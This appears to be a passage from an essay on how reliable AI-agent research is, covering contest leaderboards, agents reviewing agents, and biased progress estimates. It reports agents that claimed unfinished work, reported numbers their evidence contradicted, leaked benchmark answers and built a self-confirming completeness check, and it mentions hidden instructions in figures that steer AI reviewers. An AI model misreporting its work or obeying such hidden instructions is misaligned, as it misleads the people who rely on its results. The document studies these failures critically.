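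The required margin prevents nearly all of this. Entrants had to show that their gain exceeded 0.005 nats, not just zero, so the 1% rate applies to an entry whose true gain is exactly 0.005. If the noise was similar to the speedrun's, the average of three runs has a standard error of about 0.0008 nats. An entry with no true gain would have to score six standard errors above its true value, which happens by chance about once in a billion tries. Private trials would mainly help entries whose true gain was already close to 0.005, and those are real improvements.

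OpenAI also reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard. These reproductions served as confirmation runs and guarded against mistakes and cheating, so the leaderboard probably contains few entries that were no better than their predecessors.

The rest of the contest's record is much less reliable. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found scores for 1,478 submissions, of which OpenAI had verified 61, or 4%. They set aside 48 with scores below 0.9 because they suspected validation data had leaked into the models.

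Invalid methods can also pass any significance test, because their advantage appears with every seed. Some submissions that broke the rules scored unusually well, and other agents sometimes copied the idea and developed it further. When hundreds of submissions were arriving in a day, OpenAI's staff could no longer inspect each one, so they built a triage bot on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to flag suspicious entries for human review. OpenAI does not report how many invalid entries the bot caught or missed.

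It is even harder to tell which techniques worked, because most submissions combined many. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared submissions with and without each of 84 techniques. Those that used GPTQ, a way of storing weights at lower precision, scored 0.155 bits per byte better on average, but this advantage disappeared among the 429 submissions that scored below 1.10. GPTQ may still be useful, since most of these strong submissions used it and the others may have had something equally good. But an agent that compared averages across all submissions would have greatly overestimated its effect.

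N-gram backoff, a technique that mixes the network's predictions with counts of short sequences, kept a clear advantage among the strong entries. Entries that used it still scored 0.080 better on average, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.10. All the submissions in the comparison scored below 1.10, so the average with n-gram backoff must be below 1.02. The best verified score was 1.058, so the apparent advantage depends on scores that nobody verified, and some of them may come from the invalid methods that agents copied.

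### Agents that check other agents

With thousands of submissions, much of the checking also has to be automatic. The largest test of automatic checking so far is a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers. According to Maier, 936 agents at 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing 936 studies, mostly experiments on language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them.

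The agents avoided human publishing's habit of favoring positive results. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, agents cited both equally often, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

However, 68% of 552 abstracts with null results made the opposite mistake of treating a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. In training experiments this will often be wrong, since a test with five runs per recipe misses a gain of one σ about two thirds of the time. An automated record could therefore miss real improvements as well as include false ones.

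The agents checked each other's work better when they ran the code. One laboratory founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so the objection was almost useless for telling whether a draft was sound. A guest editor then turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did in 24 of 120.

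In one episode, the journal's agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and, within 15 minutes, found a mismatch between the code and the paper's claims in all three. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found leaked benchmark answers. Without the leaked answers, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the agent withdrew the paper.

*Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports as its headline finding that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's. This needs some caution because two language models rated the papers from their text alone, and text-only judges did poorly elsewhere in the same study. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly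 from human ones. This suggests that the procedure matters more than whether agents or people follow it, though the evidence is weak because only one laboratory had such a procedure.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which an automated check caught a false positive. An AI reviewer reran every draft that the research agents wrote. One draft reported a gain from adding embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the input. The agent's own control runs, with scrambled embeddings or other random seeds, had produced changes just as large. The agent had written a rule for this situation before seeing the results but hadn't applied it. After the review, the agent rewrote the paper to state that the gain "was not established".

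Agents are much less reliable at checking their own work. In *Into the Unknown*, only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity check. The paper didn't match its code in 90 submissions, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and the agent claimed work it had never completed in 68. Lee and colleagues examined 64 submissions more closely and found that in 58 the agent had accepted a limited check as proof of more than it showed. For example, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its launch script and then built its completeness check from the same script, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

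Newer models did better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 problems, while six of the nine agents passed on none. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and one failed item was enough to fail a paper. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another company regrade 30 of the submissions, and it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. The figure of 114 failures therefore depends a good deal on the judge, though both judges ranked the companies' agents in the same order.

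Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. About four fifths of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files accepts 87% to 95% of these errors. Their checker also tests whether the context matches, and 78 of the 85 numbers it certified were correct. However, it certified fewer than a quarter of all the numbers, and most of those it couldn't certify were also correct.

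Automated checkers are improving quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) found that the share of known errors language models catch in economics papers rose from around 30% to 99% in about eighteen months. The rate drops when a paper contains several errors, and the models' stated confidence is a poor guide to when a person should check the paper. Authors can also try to manipulate the checker. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) points to cases where instructions hidden in published figures can steer AI reviewers.

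Even a perfect reader of papers and code can't detect a lucky training run if the agent reports the winning score exactly as logged, because there is no discrepancy to find.

### What this does to estimates of AI progress

People often estimate how fast AI research is moving by adding up the gains from separate experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) warns that the winner's curse can badly bias such totals in A/B testing. In the 10,000-candidate example, the measured gains of the 590 changes that pass a 5% test add up to about 1,255 standard errors, more than seven times their true total of 165.

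The bias can also hide a slowdown. With a base rate of 20% instead of 2%, the same test gives a measured total of about 3,270 and a true total of 1,645. If the base rate falls from 20% to 2%, true progress drops by 90%, but measured progress drops by only 62%, because useless changes make up a larger share of the measured total. A lab that tracks the sum of its reported gains will notice too late that it is running out of good ideas.

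Confirmation runs remove most of this error. If the lab gives every change that passes the 5% screen four fresh runs and a 1% test, and adds up only the gains from those fresh runs, the total is about 14% too high. Retraining the first and last recipes with new seeds and comparing them directly is better still than adding up gains.

The NanoGPT speedrun comes close to this, because each record times the whole recipe. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Edits that save no time can't inflate that factor.

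The speedrun's public record lists only the attempts that succeeded, and nobody knows how many failed. Four of the 77 records credit both an AI agent and a human contributor, but there is no public account of how much computing time the agents used, how many ideas they tried or how much the people guided them. Some of the ideas may also have been in public code or papers that the agents' models were trained on.

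Records can't show how productive the research was unless they include how much effort each one took. One team may set a record after ten runs and another may need 10,000 for an equal gain, yet the two entries look the same. A quick series of records could therefore mean that agents have better ideas or that they make more attempts. An evaluator could find out which by starting agents from an old record, logging every run, and comparing their progress per GPU-hour with the progress of people who started from the same record.
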